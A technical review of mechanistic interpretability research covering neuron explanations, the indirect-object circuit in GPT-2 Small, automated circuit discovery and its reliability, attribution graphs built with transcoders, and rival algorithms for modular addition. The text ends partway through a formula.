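The two views differ most clearly about which concepts share a neuron. If a network puts concepts together whenever they don't interfere with each other, the combinations should be largely arbitrary, and retraining from different random weights should produce different ones. If a neuron instead comes to respond to more concepts by generalising, related concepts should share a neuron in every run. Researchers could count how often the same pairs of concepts share a neuron across runs, and compare this with random pairs from the same layer.

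Saved copies of a model from different stages of training would allow a stricter test. According to Cammarata, the next trigger a neuron gains should be close to those it already has. A judge could be shown a neuron's early triggers and try to pick its later one from a list that includes triggers of other neurons. This would prevent anyone from inventing a connection after learning the answer.

Ablation could also help. If a neuron has two unrelated meanings, later layers must use other neurons to tell them apart, so removing those other neurons should make the model confuse the two meanings. The "John" neuron shouldn't cause this confusion, because its output is useful in both contexts.

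None of these tests would show whether neurons are the best units to study. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* reports that in AlexNet, another early image network, neurons gave less complete and less understandable explanations than principal components, the directions along which activations vary most. Researchers could run Goodfire's simulation test on principal components and SAE features, using the same model and texts.

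The choice of test texts matters too. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) suggests trying the descriptions on gibberish, jailbreaks, tokens that cause strange behaviour, and patterns that a model can learn only from the prompt. A description based on ordinary text might fail on these inputs, where people most need to predict what a model will do.

The group that ran the 23-model test has announced a labelling study to test the 90% figure. For the test to be fair, the group will need to decide how strong an activation must be to count, and what qualifies as one job, before anyone looks at the neurons.

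## Do circuits found for single tasks hold up when others test them?

Published circuits hold up in part. They usually contain components that matter for the task, and on their own they reproduce much of the model's behaviour on prompts like those used to find them. But the best-known circuits include connections that the model doesn't need, and a second search can return a rather different circuit for the same task. Circuits made of whole attention heads and MLP layers are also not very specific to their tasks, because removing the circuit for an unrelated task can harm performance almost as much as removing the task's own circuit.

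### How GPT-2 Small picks the right name

The best-known circuit is the one GPT-2 Small uses for indirect object identification, the task from the dispute over patching. The model has to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John got to the park, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) tested the model on prompts generated from 15 templates with random names, places and objects. The right name had a higher logit than the other name on 99.3% of the prompts, and the average difference was 3.56.

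A simple procedure solves the task: find the names, discard any that occur twice, and output the one that remains. To see whether the model does this, Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the output. They used path patching to replace what each head sent directly to the output with what it would have sent if the prompt had contained three unrelated names. A few heads had a large effect. They then looked for the heads that influenced those heads, and so on. This gave them 26 of the model's 144 heads, in seven groups:

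| Group | Position | What the heads do |
|---|---|---|
| Previous-token heads | The word after the first "John" | Record that the previous word was "John" |
| Induction heads | The second "John" | Attend to the word after the first "John" and signal where the name occurred before |
| Duplicate-token heads | The second "John" | Attend to the first "John" and send a similar signal |
| S-inhibition heads (S for subject) | "to" | Pass the signal on, which steers the name mover heads away from "John" |
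| Name mover heads | "to" | Attend to "Mary" and raise its score |
| Negative name mover heads | "to" | Attend to names and lower their scores |
| Backup name mover heads | "to" | Take over when the name mover heads are ablated |

Wang and colleagues tested some of these roles separately. The three name mover heads put an average of 59% of their attention on "Mary". To check that these heads copy names in general, the researchers calculated what each would output if it attended only to a given name. That name was among the top five tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. Patching the four S-inhibition heads moved the name movers' attention from "Mary" towards the first "John". The S-inhibition heads' signal contains both the repeated name and its earlier position, and the position matters more.

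Induction heads normally raise the score of the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current token, but in this circuit later heads use the induction heads' output as a pointer. The role of the negative name mover heads is less clear. Wang and colleagues speculate that these heads make the model less confident, which would limit the loss when it is wrong.

The circuit includes only attention heads, and Wang and colleagues left every MLP layer intact. When they ablated all the MLP layers except the first, the model could no longer do the task. The 26 heads therefore explain how the model moves information about the names, but not the whole computation.

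### Faithfulness and the backup heads

To measure faithfulness, Wang and colleagues replaced every head outside the circuit with its average output on prompts containing three unrelated names, which removes any sign of which name is repeated. The circuit's average logit difference was within 0.46 of the full model's 3.56, so it kept 87% of the model's performance.

Wang and colleagues then ablated all three name mover heads. The logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads took over copying "Mary" to the output. The researchers chose the eight with the largest direct effect and called them backup name mover heads. Four of these closely resembled the originals, while the others behaved in various ways, such as copying both names equally. Wang and colleagues suggested that the backups came from dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network. *The Hydra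 Effect* later reported similar compensation in models trained without dropout, so dropout can't be the whole explanation.

Backup heads also show why a circuit can be faithful but incomplete. Suppose a model has two copies of a mechanism and needs only one. A circuit containing one copy would match the model perfectly, yet it would leave out half of what the model has. Wang and colleagues therefore removed the same set of heads, $K$, from both the circuit $C$ and the model $M$, and compared what was left:

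$$\text{incompleteness} = \left| F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K) \right|$$

Here $F$ is the average logit difference. In the example, removing the first copy would leave the circuit with no copy, while the model would still have the second. Removing random sets of heads, or whole groups such as the name movers, produced only small differences between the circuit and the model. But a search for the worst sets found differences of up to 3.09 logits, so the circuit failed the hardest test its discoverers set. By contrast, a reduced circuit without the backup and negative heads scored well on faithfulness, within 0.1 logits of the full model.

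The explanation did lead to a successful prediction. If the model relies on detecting the repeated name, repeating both names should cause more errors. Wang and colleagues added a sentence such as "Mary had a good day", and the model gave the wrong name a higher probability than the right one 23% of the time. When the added sentence mentioned John instead, this happened only 0.4% of the time. They admit that someone could have thought of this test without knowing the circuit.

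### Searching for circuits automatically

Tracing a circuit by hand takes a lot of work, so researchers have automated the search. They treat the model as a graph whose nodes are attention heads and MLP layers. An edge connects two nodes if the later one reads what the earlier one wrote to the residual stream. Even Pythia-410M, a small model, has 80,581 edges.

Automatic circuit discovery (ACDC), from 2023, starts with the full graph and tries removing one edge at a time. It replaces what the edge carries with the value from a corrupted prompt, and leaves the edge out for good if

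$$D(C \setminus \{e\}) - D(C) < \tau$$

where $D$ measures how far the circuit's predictions are from the full model's, $e$ is the edge and $\tau$ is a threshold that the researchers choose. If two edges do the same job, ACDC may remove whichever it tries first and then have to keep the other. The result can therefore depend on the order of the search.

ACDC needs a separate pass through the model for every edge it tries. Edge attribution patching (EAP) estimates the effects of all edges at once. Seth, Gosalia and colleagues (2026), in *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability*, give the score of the edge from component $u$ to component $v$ as

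$$s(u \to v) = (x_u - x'_u)^{\top}\, \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial x_v}$$

The first factor is the difference between $u$'s outputs on the clean and corrupted prompts. The second is the gradient, or how quickly the performance measure $\mathcal{L}$ changes with the input to $v$. Researchers then keep the edges with the highest scores. The estimate assumes that the gradient stays the same between the two prompts. If performance has levelled off at the clean prompt, the gradient there is near zero, and EAP can miss an important edge. A variant, EAP-IG, reduces this problem by averaging the gradient at several points between the prompts.

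### The same circuit can get different scores

Wang and colleagues divided the circuit's logit difference by the full model's. Others also subtract a baseline. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, calculate

$$f = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(G) - m(\varnothing)}$$

where $m$ is the logit difference, $G$ is the full model, and $\varnothing$ is the model with every component corrupted. Suppose the corrupted prompt swaps the names, and the logit difference is 4 in the full model, 3 in the circuit and −4 with everything corrupted. The circuit then scores 7/8, or 88%, with this formula, but 3/4, or 75%, with the simple ratio.

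Faithfulness scores also depend on the choice of ablation, which was the main point of *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust*, by Joseph Miller and others. Seth and colleagues cite it for the finding that changing the ablation method can reverse the ranking of circuit discovery methods, so published scores are hard to compare.

Researchers must also decide which connections, or edges, to keep. Many studies keep all the outgoing edges of any component that has at least one edge in the circuit. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) compared this with keeping only the selected edges. In five models, it tested the edges that its searches found under every condition. Accuracy on a copying task was between 12% and 62% with only those edges, and between 51% and 99% when the components' other outgoing edges were kept too. Keeping all outgoing edges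 therefore raises the circuit's measured accuracy by including edges that the search rejected.

The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB), released in 2025, makes comparisons between circuit discovery methods fairer by ranking them on a fixed set of tasks. It measures how well the circuits they find recover the full model's behaviour, and Bayat Makou and colleagues report that a version of EAP-IG has the best average score. A high ranking is evidence that a method finds faithful circuits, but it doesn't show that a circuit is the only one for its task or that it is specific to that task.

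### Formal tests on six circuits

In *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024) turned the usual claims about circuits into statistical tests. The strict versions ask three questions:

- **Equivalence.** Are the circuit and the full model about equally likely to do better on a random prompt?
- **Independence.** After the circuit is gone, is the rest of the model's performance unrelated to the full model's? Any remaining relationship means that some relevant information is still there.
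- **Minimality.** Does every edge matter more than irrelevant edges added at random?

The tests covered six circuits. Two came from transformers that researchers had compiled from programs, so the correct circuits were known. The other four came from trained models. They include the docstring circuit, which predicts the next variable name in Python documentation, and the greater-than circuit, which completes phrases such as "from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a later year.

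| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two compiled circuits | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Induction (small transformer) | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Docstring (small transformer) | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Indirect object (GPT-2 Small) | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Greater-than (GPT-2 Small) | Fail | Fail | Fail |

The equivalence test is very demanding. A circuit that reached exactly 87% of the model's logit difference on every prompt would fail because it would score below the model in every comparison, although most people would call it a good approximation. The minimality failures are more informative, because Shi and colleagues could remove about 20% of the edges in the indirect-object circuit and about half of those in the greater-than circuit with little effect on faithfulness.

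Both circuits did much better when compared with random circuits. They were significantly more faithful than random circuits containing 90% of the model's edges. A random circuit of that size will usually be missing some edges that the task needs, so this result isn't very surprising, but it shows that the published circuits are far from arbitrary. Removing either circuit also did more damage than removing a random circuit of the same size.

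A large drop in performance after removing a circuit is not enough to show that the circuit is good. When Shi and colleagues used corrupted prompts for the ablation, corrupting only the indirect-object or greater-than circuit did more damage than corrupting the whole model. This didn't happen with zero ablation.

### Different heads, same algorithm

Wang and colleagues studied one fully trained model. In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) looked for the same circuit in Pythia models with 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters. They used copies of the models saved during training on 300 billion tokens.

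Individual heads changed function during training. In the smallest of these models, one head began to act as a name mover after about 4 billion tokens and suddenly stopped at about 30 billion. Other heads took over, and the model remained good at the task.

To test whether the algorithm had also changed, Tigges and colleagues identified the heads of each type again at every checkpoint they examined and measured how much of the effect at each step came from heads of the expected type. These heads accounted for more than 70% of the effect at the final step, in which heads write the answer to the output, and generally more than 50% at the earlier steps. These shares stayed fairly stable once the circuit had formed, and they were also high in the larger models.

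This replication, by a new team on another family of models, supports the account of the algorithm more strongly than it supports any list of heads. Some details differed. The 160-million-parameter model's circuit had no duplicate-token heads. Heads that lower the scores of repeated names helped the Pythia models because they mainly suppressed "John", whereas in GPT-2 they suppressed the right answer. Tigges and colleagues caution that harder tasks might allow a wider range of algorithms.

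### A second search often finds a different circuit

In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, presented at ICML 2026, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard treated a circuit as an estimate from a limited sample of prompts. They used EAP-IG to find circuits for three tasks in GPT-2 Small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B, and repeated the search on 100 random resamples of each dataset. They drew prompts with replacement, so some appeared several times in a resample and others not at all.

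Méloux and colleagues measured overlap with the Jaccard index, which is the number of edges two circuits share divided by the number in at least one of them. The average across models and tasks was 0.561. With that overlap, two circuits of 100 edges each would share about 72. The average was higher for newly generated datasets (0.790) and for paraphrased prompts (0.799). They tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if its average overlap under resampling is above 0.8.

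Part of the instability comes from the model itself. Even exact patching of each edge in GPT-2 Small gave effects that varied between prompts, with a standard deviation of about half the mean. Estimates from edge attribution patching (EAP) were noisier, with a standard deviation often larger than the mean.

Some of the circuits were also poor explanations of the model's behavior. On the indirect-object task, the circuits for the instruction-tuned Llama model gave a different answer from the full model on 69–82% of prompts. Low overlap between circuits like these reflects the search method more than how the model works.

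Bayat Makou and colleagues asked whether circuits that look different also do different things. They used a copying task in which the model is given A B C D, some other words and then A B C, and must predict D. They ran ACDC on prompts made from words in four frequency bands, from rare to common, and on a mixture. Three searches per condition in each of five Pythia models gave 75 circuits.

In the largest model, with 1.4 billion parameters, circuits for the same band overlapped by 0.385 on average, and circuits for different bands overlapped by 0.366. Rerunning the search with new prompts changed the circuit nearly as much as changing the band. A researcher who ran only one search for rare words and one for common words could easily conclude that the model uses a different mechanism for each.

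Other tests suggested a single mechanism. Bayat Makou and colleagues took the edges found for only one band and added them to the edges shared by all conditions. The accuracy gain on the other bands was 81–97% of the gain on the edges' original band. In models above the smallest size, edges found in at least three of the five conditions recovered almost all of the circuits' accuracy. Some of the shared edges involved the familiar previous-token and induction heads.

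To check that their method could detect a real difference, the researchers also trained small transformers to follow one of two rules depending on a cue. They confirmed by ablation that six of these models used different components for each rule. In these models, the method found a different circuit for each rule, and the circuits behaved differently.

The circuits weren't perfectly interchangeable, though. In the largest model, the circuits for the two rarer bands were 92% accurate on the more common words, but those for the more common bands were only 72% accurate on the rarer words. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute this gap to the rare-word circuits being larger and containing most of the edges that the others use. They did not test for differences between token positions or between features inside a component.

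### One circuit can combine several mechanisms

A circuit can score well on average and still fail on some prompts. Bayat Makou and colleagues cite a 2024 study by uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso, which found that the indirect-object circuit can fail systematically on some ordinary inputs.

A possible reason is that the model handles different versions of a task in different ways. Rai and colleagues first showed what happens when a dataset mixes two tasks on purpose. One was addition. The other was keeping track of objects, as in "The cup is in box A and the pen is in box B. Box A contains the". In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, faithfulness on the two tasks was:

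| Prompts used to find the circuit | Addition | Objects in boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Objects in boxes | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The mixed circuit scores very well, but nearly all of its edges came from one or both of the separate circuits. A high score is therefore no evidence that the model uses a single mechanism.

Rai and colleagues then changed the wording, difficulty or subject matter within single tasks, and tested the circuit for each version on the others. They compared 136 pairs of versions across three models. In 43 pairs, both circuits worked on each other's prompts. In 86, only one did, and in seven, neither did. On the indirect-object task, three of 21 pairs worked in both directions. One circuit in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, for questions about the first object in a list, scored 0.93 on those questions but 0.27 on questions about the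 eighth.

This doesn't contradict the copying study, because changing how common the words are doesn't change the task's structure. In both studies, the overlap between circuits was a poor guide to their function. Testing circuits on each other's prompts is more informative. Rai and colleagues found a median overlap of 0.54 for pairs in which each circuit worked on the other's prompts and 0.55 for pairs in which only one did.

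They propose grouping prompts by which edges seem to matter for each one, then finding a circuit for each group. This separated the prompts well for all seven pairs in which neither version's circuit had worked on the other, but the resulting circuits showed a clear division of labour for only four of them, compared with two when the groups were random. For the other pairs of versions, the method did not consistently beat random grouping.

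### Is a circuit specific to its task?

Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, compared circuits for six tasks, including addition, indirect objects and school science questions, in five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters. They found the most important 10% of components for each of 1,000 prompts, and defined a task's circuit as the components that appeared for at least half of the prompts. They then zeroed each circuit and measured accuracy on all six tasks. They did the same with individual neurons. With EAP-IG, the results were:

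| | Heads and MLP layers | Neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Median share of a prompt's components that belong to the task's circuit | 88.6% | 3.9% |
| Extra loss of accuracy from removing the task's own circuit instead of another task's | 0.7 points | 29.4 points |

Circuits of whole components are therefore consistent across prompts but barely specific to a task. Neuron circuits are much more specific, but few neurons recur from prompt to prompt, so these circuits don't describe the task as a whole. A preliminary test of circuits built from learned features gave results similar to those for neuron circuits.

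The choice of method affected the whole-component circuits more than the task did. The circuits EAP-IG found for two different tasks overlapped by 0.56 on average, while the circuits that EAP-IG and another method, relevance patching, found for the same task overlapped by 0.23.

Much of the lack of specificity may come from MLP layers. In Llama-3.2-3B, 14 of the 17 components shared by all six circuits were MLP layers, and removing an entire MLP layer would probably harm almost any task. The circuit that Wang and colleagues described contains only attention heads, so this result does not show that its name mover or S-inhibition heads are general-purpose.

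However, Li and Subramani cite work by Jack Merullo and others, who found that 78% of the heads in GPT-2 Medium's indirect-object circuit also belonged to its circuit for a task about coloured objects. Merullo's group took this as a sign that the two tasks share an algorithm. Li and Subramani point out that heads needed for every task would produce the same overlap, so researchers should also compare unrelated tasks.

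Addition was the main exception. When Li and Subramani compared the addition circuit with another circuit and removed only the components unique to the addition circuit, the model lost 95% of its accuracy on addition and 25% on the other tasks. For each of the other five tasks, removing such components hurt the other tasks about as much as the task itself, or more.

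## What do attribution graphs show, and who has checked them?

An attribution graph maps how learned features influenced one another, and the output, on a single prompt. Some graphs have correctly predicted how a model's answer changes when researchers alter its activations, so the method can uncover real intermediate steps. But a graph describes an imitation of the model and doesn't explain why the model attends where it does. Several groups have rebuilt the method on small open models and produced sensible graphs, but the best-known findings are about Claude 3.5 Haiku, whose weights Anthropic has not released.

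### Imitating the MLP layers

Features are hard to trace through MLP layers because one feature may involve many neurons, each with its own nonlinearity. In *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024) explored replacing the MLP layer with a transcoder, a wider layer with few features active at a time. Unlike a sparse autoencoder, which reconstructs the activation it is given, a transcoder learns to produce the MLP layer's output from the layer's input.

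At Anthropic, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, developed a cross-layer version. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer, but can contribute to the MLP output of that layer and every later one:

$$a^{\ell} = \mathrm{JumpReLU}\left(W_{\mathrm{enc}}^{\ell}\, x^{\ell}\right) \qquad\qquad \hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{\mathrm{dec}}^{\ell' \to \ell}\, a^{\ell'}$$

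Here $x^{\ell}$ is the residual stream at layer $\ell$, $a^{\ell}$ contains the activations of that layer's features, and $\hat{y}^{\ell}$ approximates the MLP output. JumpReLU sets values below a threshold to zero. As with a sparse autoencoder, training penalises both errors and active features.

The largest transcoder for an 18-layer research model had 10 million features, with an average of 88 active per token, and an error of about 11.5%. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, the figures were 30 million features, 235 active and an error of 21.7%.

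### From the imitation to a graph

Replacing all the MLP layers with the transcoder gives a replacement model. The replacement model's top prediction matched the original research model's on 50% of test prompts. Ameisen and colleagues used only tokens that the original model predicted correctly but with less than 80% confidence, so easy tokens don't inflate this figure.

To study one prompt, the researchers build a "local" replacement model that gives exactly the same output as the original. They add each layer's remaining error back in as a constant, and freeze the attention patterns and normalisation factors at their values in the original model. The outputs match exactly only because the researchers have supplied whatever the transcoder missed.

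Freezing these parts makes the interactions between features linear. The direct effect of feature $s$ on a later feature $t$ is

$$e_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}$$

where $a_s$ is the activation of $s$, and $w_{s \to t}$ adds up every path between them through the residual stream and the frozen attention heads. If $a_s$ is 4 and the weight is 0.5, then $s$ contributes 2 to the input of $t$. These effects are the edges of the graph. Its nodes are the active features, the tokens of the prompt, the errors and the likely next tokens.

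Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so the next step is pruning. Ameisen and colleagues ignore the signs of the edges, scale those entering each node so that they sum to one, and collect them in a matrix $A$. Adding up paths of every length gives

$$B = A + A^2 + A^3 + \dots = (I - A)^{-1} - I$$

which measures how much each node influences the output, directly or through other nodes. They keep the nodes responsible for about 80% of the influence, which typically leaves a tenth of them. Researchers then label the remaining features, mostly by reading texts that activate them, and group similar ones by hand. Finally, they change these groups in the original model to see whether the graph was right.

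### From Dallas to Austin

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku. The model completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It might first work out that Dallas is in Texas, or it might have memorised a link between Dallas and Austin.

The graph suggested that it does both. "Dallas" features activated "Texas" features, and features for the word "capital" activated others that promote the names of capitals. These two paths led to features that promote "Austin". The graph also showed a direct connection from "Dallas" to "Austin".

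Lindsey and colleagues tested this on the original model. Suppressing the "Dallas" features weakened the "Texas" features but barely affected those that promote capitals, and the model named other state capitals instead. Suppressing the features that promote capitals made the model give answers that weren't capitals. The researchers then ran a prompt about Oakland to find features for California. When they suppressed the "Texas" features in the Dallas prompt and activated the "California" ones, the model answered "Sacramento".

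The swap is the best evidence for the intermediate step, because a memorised link from Dallas to Austin would not produce Sacramento. The measurements inside the model are weaker evidence. Ameisen and colleagues explain that their interventions nearly guarantee the direct effects between features, so the test is whether the effects further along match. To change the output, they often had to set features to a negative multiple of their normal value instead of zero. They suspect that their features capture only part of each mechanism.

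Lindsey and colleagues also found signs of planning in poetry. After the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", Claude wrote a line ending in "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model wrote a line suited to "habit". In 25 other poems, activating features for "rabbit" or "green" made the line end in that word 70% of the time. But they found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. The model may not always plan, or the transcoder may lack the relevant features.

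### What the graphs leave out

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that the graphs give satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They say their case studies are successes, and that even these capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

One reason is the error nodes, which influence other nodes but have no traceable inputs. Two scores measure how much they matter. Completeness is the share of the inputs to important nodes that comes from features or prompt tokens instead of errors. The replacement score is the share of influence on the output that researchers can trace back to the prompt along paths with no error nodes. If features supply 80% of the input at each of two steps, completeness is 80%, but the replacement score is 0.8 × 0.8, or 64%. In one published example, the cross-layer graph scored 0.80 for completeness and 0.61 for replacement. Errors can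 also hide the whole mechanism. When Claude refused a request for malware written in scrambled letters, almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were errors.

A more basic gap is that the method takes attention patterns as given. For the prompt "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", the graph shows that the model outputs "Sally" because "Sally" appeared earlier. It doesn't show that an attention head attended to that earlier "Sally" because "Aunt" came before it, which the theory of induction heads explains. When Claude answers a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, the graph traces the answer "B" to the token "B" but not to the model's knowledge of the date. Ameisen and colleagues call the graphs "essentially useless" in many such cases.

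The graphs also show only active features, but a model may give an answer because something suppressed a feature. In Claude, for example, features for a familiar name suppress features that represent being unable to answer. To find such cases, researchers have to guess which inactive features matter or compare pairs of prompts.

### What other groups could repeat

The Dallas swap, the rhymes and the other case studies come from Claude 3.5 Haiku. Outsiders can read the published graphs, but they can't run new interventions without the model's weights. They also lack the weights of the 18-layer research model, so they can't recompute many of the scores that Ameisen and colleagues used to evaluate the method. But other groups can test the method on different models.

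In May 2025, participants in Anthropic's fellowship programme and the organisation Decode Research released software for making attribution graphs of open models (Anthropic, *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools*, 2025). Neuronpedia, a website run by Decode, lets people make these graphs without writing code. It hosts, for example, a graph of the Dallas prompt for Google's Gemma-2-2B. Goodfire and the non-profit research group EleutherAI wrote their own versions of the software.

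That August, researchers from Anthropic, Decode, EleutherAI, Goodfire and Google DeepMind published a joint review, *The Circuit Analysis Research Landscape*, with an opening section by Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath. They report that the new versions reproduced many of the original findings and produced generally sensible graphs, though some parts were missing or uninterpretable. The behaviours were often less striking than Claude's because the models were small. The inventors helped write the review, so it is only partly an outside assessment.

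The review identifies two further limits. A graph records one run, so it can show how a model found the capital of the state containing Dallas but not how it stores capitals in general. Transcoders can "shatter" geometric structure, for example by splitting what another group described as a helix of numbers into separate lookup tables.

Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* is the most informative replication because researchers had already studied the greater-than task in GPT-2 Small with other methods. Goodfire used the prompt "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17". In the earlier account, certain MLP neurons promote years after the starting year and suppress years before it. Goodfire trained a cross-layer transcoder with 589,824 features, and its replacement model matched 59% of tokens.

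The graph led to relevant features, including several that respond just before larger numbers. But their effects differed from those of the neurons. The most influential feature for one of the top answers promoted years above about 60 almost regardless of the starting year, so it could favour 62 even when the starting year was 90. Another affected the output only when the starting year was 11, and a third favoured small numbers, the opposite of the correct behaviour. One feature promoted even numbers after odd ones and also responded to phrases such as "pros and cons".

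Goodfire considers this a successful replication with some unexplained differences. It selected all the features from one prompt and measured each feature's effect in isolation, which could explain part of the mismatch. The earlier account is also an imperfect standard, because the published circuit includes unnecessary edges.

By 2026, training transcoders had become easier. *CLT-Forge* (2026), an open library, reports replacement scores of about 0.8 and completeness of 0.95 on GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B. Training a transcoder for the Llama model took 17 hours on eight GPUs. *DifFRACT* (2026) applied the approach to FLUX.1, a transformer that generates images. With all 32 of its MLP layers replaced, the model kept the overall composition and style of its images but lost fine detail.

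*What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) reports that a transcoder-based replacement for a 0.6-billion-parameter model matched the original on 98.7% of tokens. This figure can't be compared directly with Anthropic's 50%, because the models and prompts were different and Anthropic had deliberately excluded easy predictions.

### The same output by different steps

A replacement model can match the original's output and still calculate it differently. A simple case, discussed on Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread, is a network that computes absolute values with two neurons per number:

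$$|x_i| = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_i) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-x_i)$$

Suppose the training data repeatedly contain one list of numbers. A transcoder could learn a single feature that recognises the list and outputs all its absolute values at once. This uses fewer active features than calculating each value separately, so it lowers the transcoder's training penalty. The output would be correct, but the graph would show memorisation even though the network calculates the values.

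Cross-layer transcoders can also skip steps. If a model turns "Dallas" into "Texas" in layer 5 and "Texas" into "Austin" in layer 10, a single "Dallas" feature could write "Texas" to the output of layer 5 and "Austin" to the output of layer 10. Both outputs would be correct, with one active feature instead of two. But if someone replaced "Texas" with "California" between the two layers, the original model would answer "Sacramento", while the transcoder imitation would still answer "Austin".

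*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, presented at ICML 2026, demonstrated this in a small network with a known logical procedure. The transcoder represented a multi-step circuit as a sum of one-step circuits, and common sparsity penalties encouraged this. A longer account of the same project gives preliminary evidence from real language models, where per-layer and cross-layer transcoders sometimes implied sharply different circuits for the same behaviour.

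Ameisen and colleagues had noticed something similar. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", the average path had 3.7 steps with per-layer transcoders and 2.3 with a cross-layer one. The per-layer graph showed "Copenhagen" and "Denmark" features reinforcing one another through the layers, which the cross-layer graph left out. Shorter paths are easier to read, but they may be shorter than the model's own. Because this bias removes steps, it gives little reason to doubt the "Texas" step, which the swap in the original model also supports.

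Ameisen and colleagues tested more generally whether the graphs predict the effects of interventions. Across 20 prompts, they ablated each feature in the graph and found a rank correlation of 0.72 between the effects on later features and the influence shown in the graph. They also made the same changes in the research model and its local replacement. One layer later, the two models had shifted in similar directions (cosine similarity of about 0.8), but the differences grew considerably over further layers. The graphs are therefore fairly reliable for nearby effects and much less reliable for long chains of effects.

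Transcoders that imitate the model more closely don't necessarily produce better graphs. *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability*, a 2025 paper from EleutherAI, improved transcoders by adding a direct linear connection from input to output. In the joint review, this connection reduced the error in imitating MLP layers but generally did not improve replacement scores. The review also describes training a GPT-2 transcoder further to match the model's final output. The gap between GPT-2's predictions and those made with the transcoder fell from 0.33 to 0.20, but the replacement score also fell slightly, from 0.723 to 0.705.

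*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) likewise found that accuracy on individual layers and accuracy of the whole replacement model can diverge. It also describes many transcoder features as "neurons in disguise". Ameisen and colleagues had found that transcoders were clearly better than neurons with weak activations removed, but if many features are close copies of neurons, some graphs may not need a transcoder. Transluce's work on Llama 3.1 8B supports this possibility, since it traced the Dallas question using the model's own neurons.

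## Can two different explanations fit the same network?

Two different explanations can fit the same network, and have done so even for small networks trained on exact arithmetic. In some of these cases, later work found that the rival explanations each described part of the same procedure. In very small networks, researchers can list every candidate explanation, and many pass the usual tests.

Arithmetic is a good task for studying the problem because the right answers are known and a small network has so few possible inputs that researchers can test them all.

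### Adding on a clock

In modular addition, the count starts again after a fixed number, as on a 12-hour clock, where 10 + 3 = 1. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add modulo 113, using 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. The network soon memorised its training examples but got other pairs right only after about 10,000 passes through the data, a delay researchers call grokking.

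Their account is that the network places numbers on circles and adds angles. For a frequency $k$, the number $a$ has the angle $wa$, where $w = 2\pi k/113$, and its embedding contains the cosine and sine of that angle. The network then combines the two inputs:

$$\cos(w(a+b)) = \cos(wa)\cos(wb) - \sin(wa)\sin(wb)$$

$$\sin(w(a+b)) = \sin(wa)\cos(wb) + \cos(wa)\sin(wb)$$

Finally, it gives each possible answer $c$ the score

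$$\cos(w(a+b-c)) = \cos(w(a+b))\cos(wc) + \sin(w(a+b))\sin(wc)$$

which reaches its maximum of 1 when $c$ is right.

On the 12-hour clock with $k = 1$, the number 10 is at 300°, with cosine 0.5 and sine −0.87, and 3 is at 90°, with cosine 0 and sine 1. The identities give the sum a cosine of 0.87 and a sine of 0.5, which is 30°, or one o'clock. The correct answer, 1, gets a score of 1, and its neighbours 0 and 2 get 0.87. Modulo 113, the gap would be only about 0.002, so the network needs several frequencies. Adding $k = 5$ to the clock raises the correct answer's total to 2, while the next-highest answers, now 3 and 11, score 1.

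The trained network used five frequencies, and a weighted sum of five cosines explained 95% of the variance in its logits. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the logits clearly raised the loss, while removing everything else lowered the loss by 70%. For 433 of the 512 neurons, a single frequency explained more than 85% of the variance. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) reports the same identities in a network that generates an image of the answer.

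### Slicing a pizza

The account requires the network to multiply cosines and sines. Attention can do this, but it is awkward for an MLP layer. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) therefore compared ordinary transformers with ones whose attention was fixed so that it could only add the two embeddings. They called the multiplying algorithm the Clock and found that the networks with fixed attention used a different one, which they called the Pizza.

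The Pizza starts from the midpoint between the two numbers on the circle:

$$\frac{E_a + E_b}{2} = \cos\left(\frac{w(a-b)}{2}\right)\left(\cos\frac{w(a+b)}{2},\ \sin\frac{w(a+b)}{2}\right)$$

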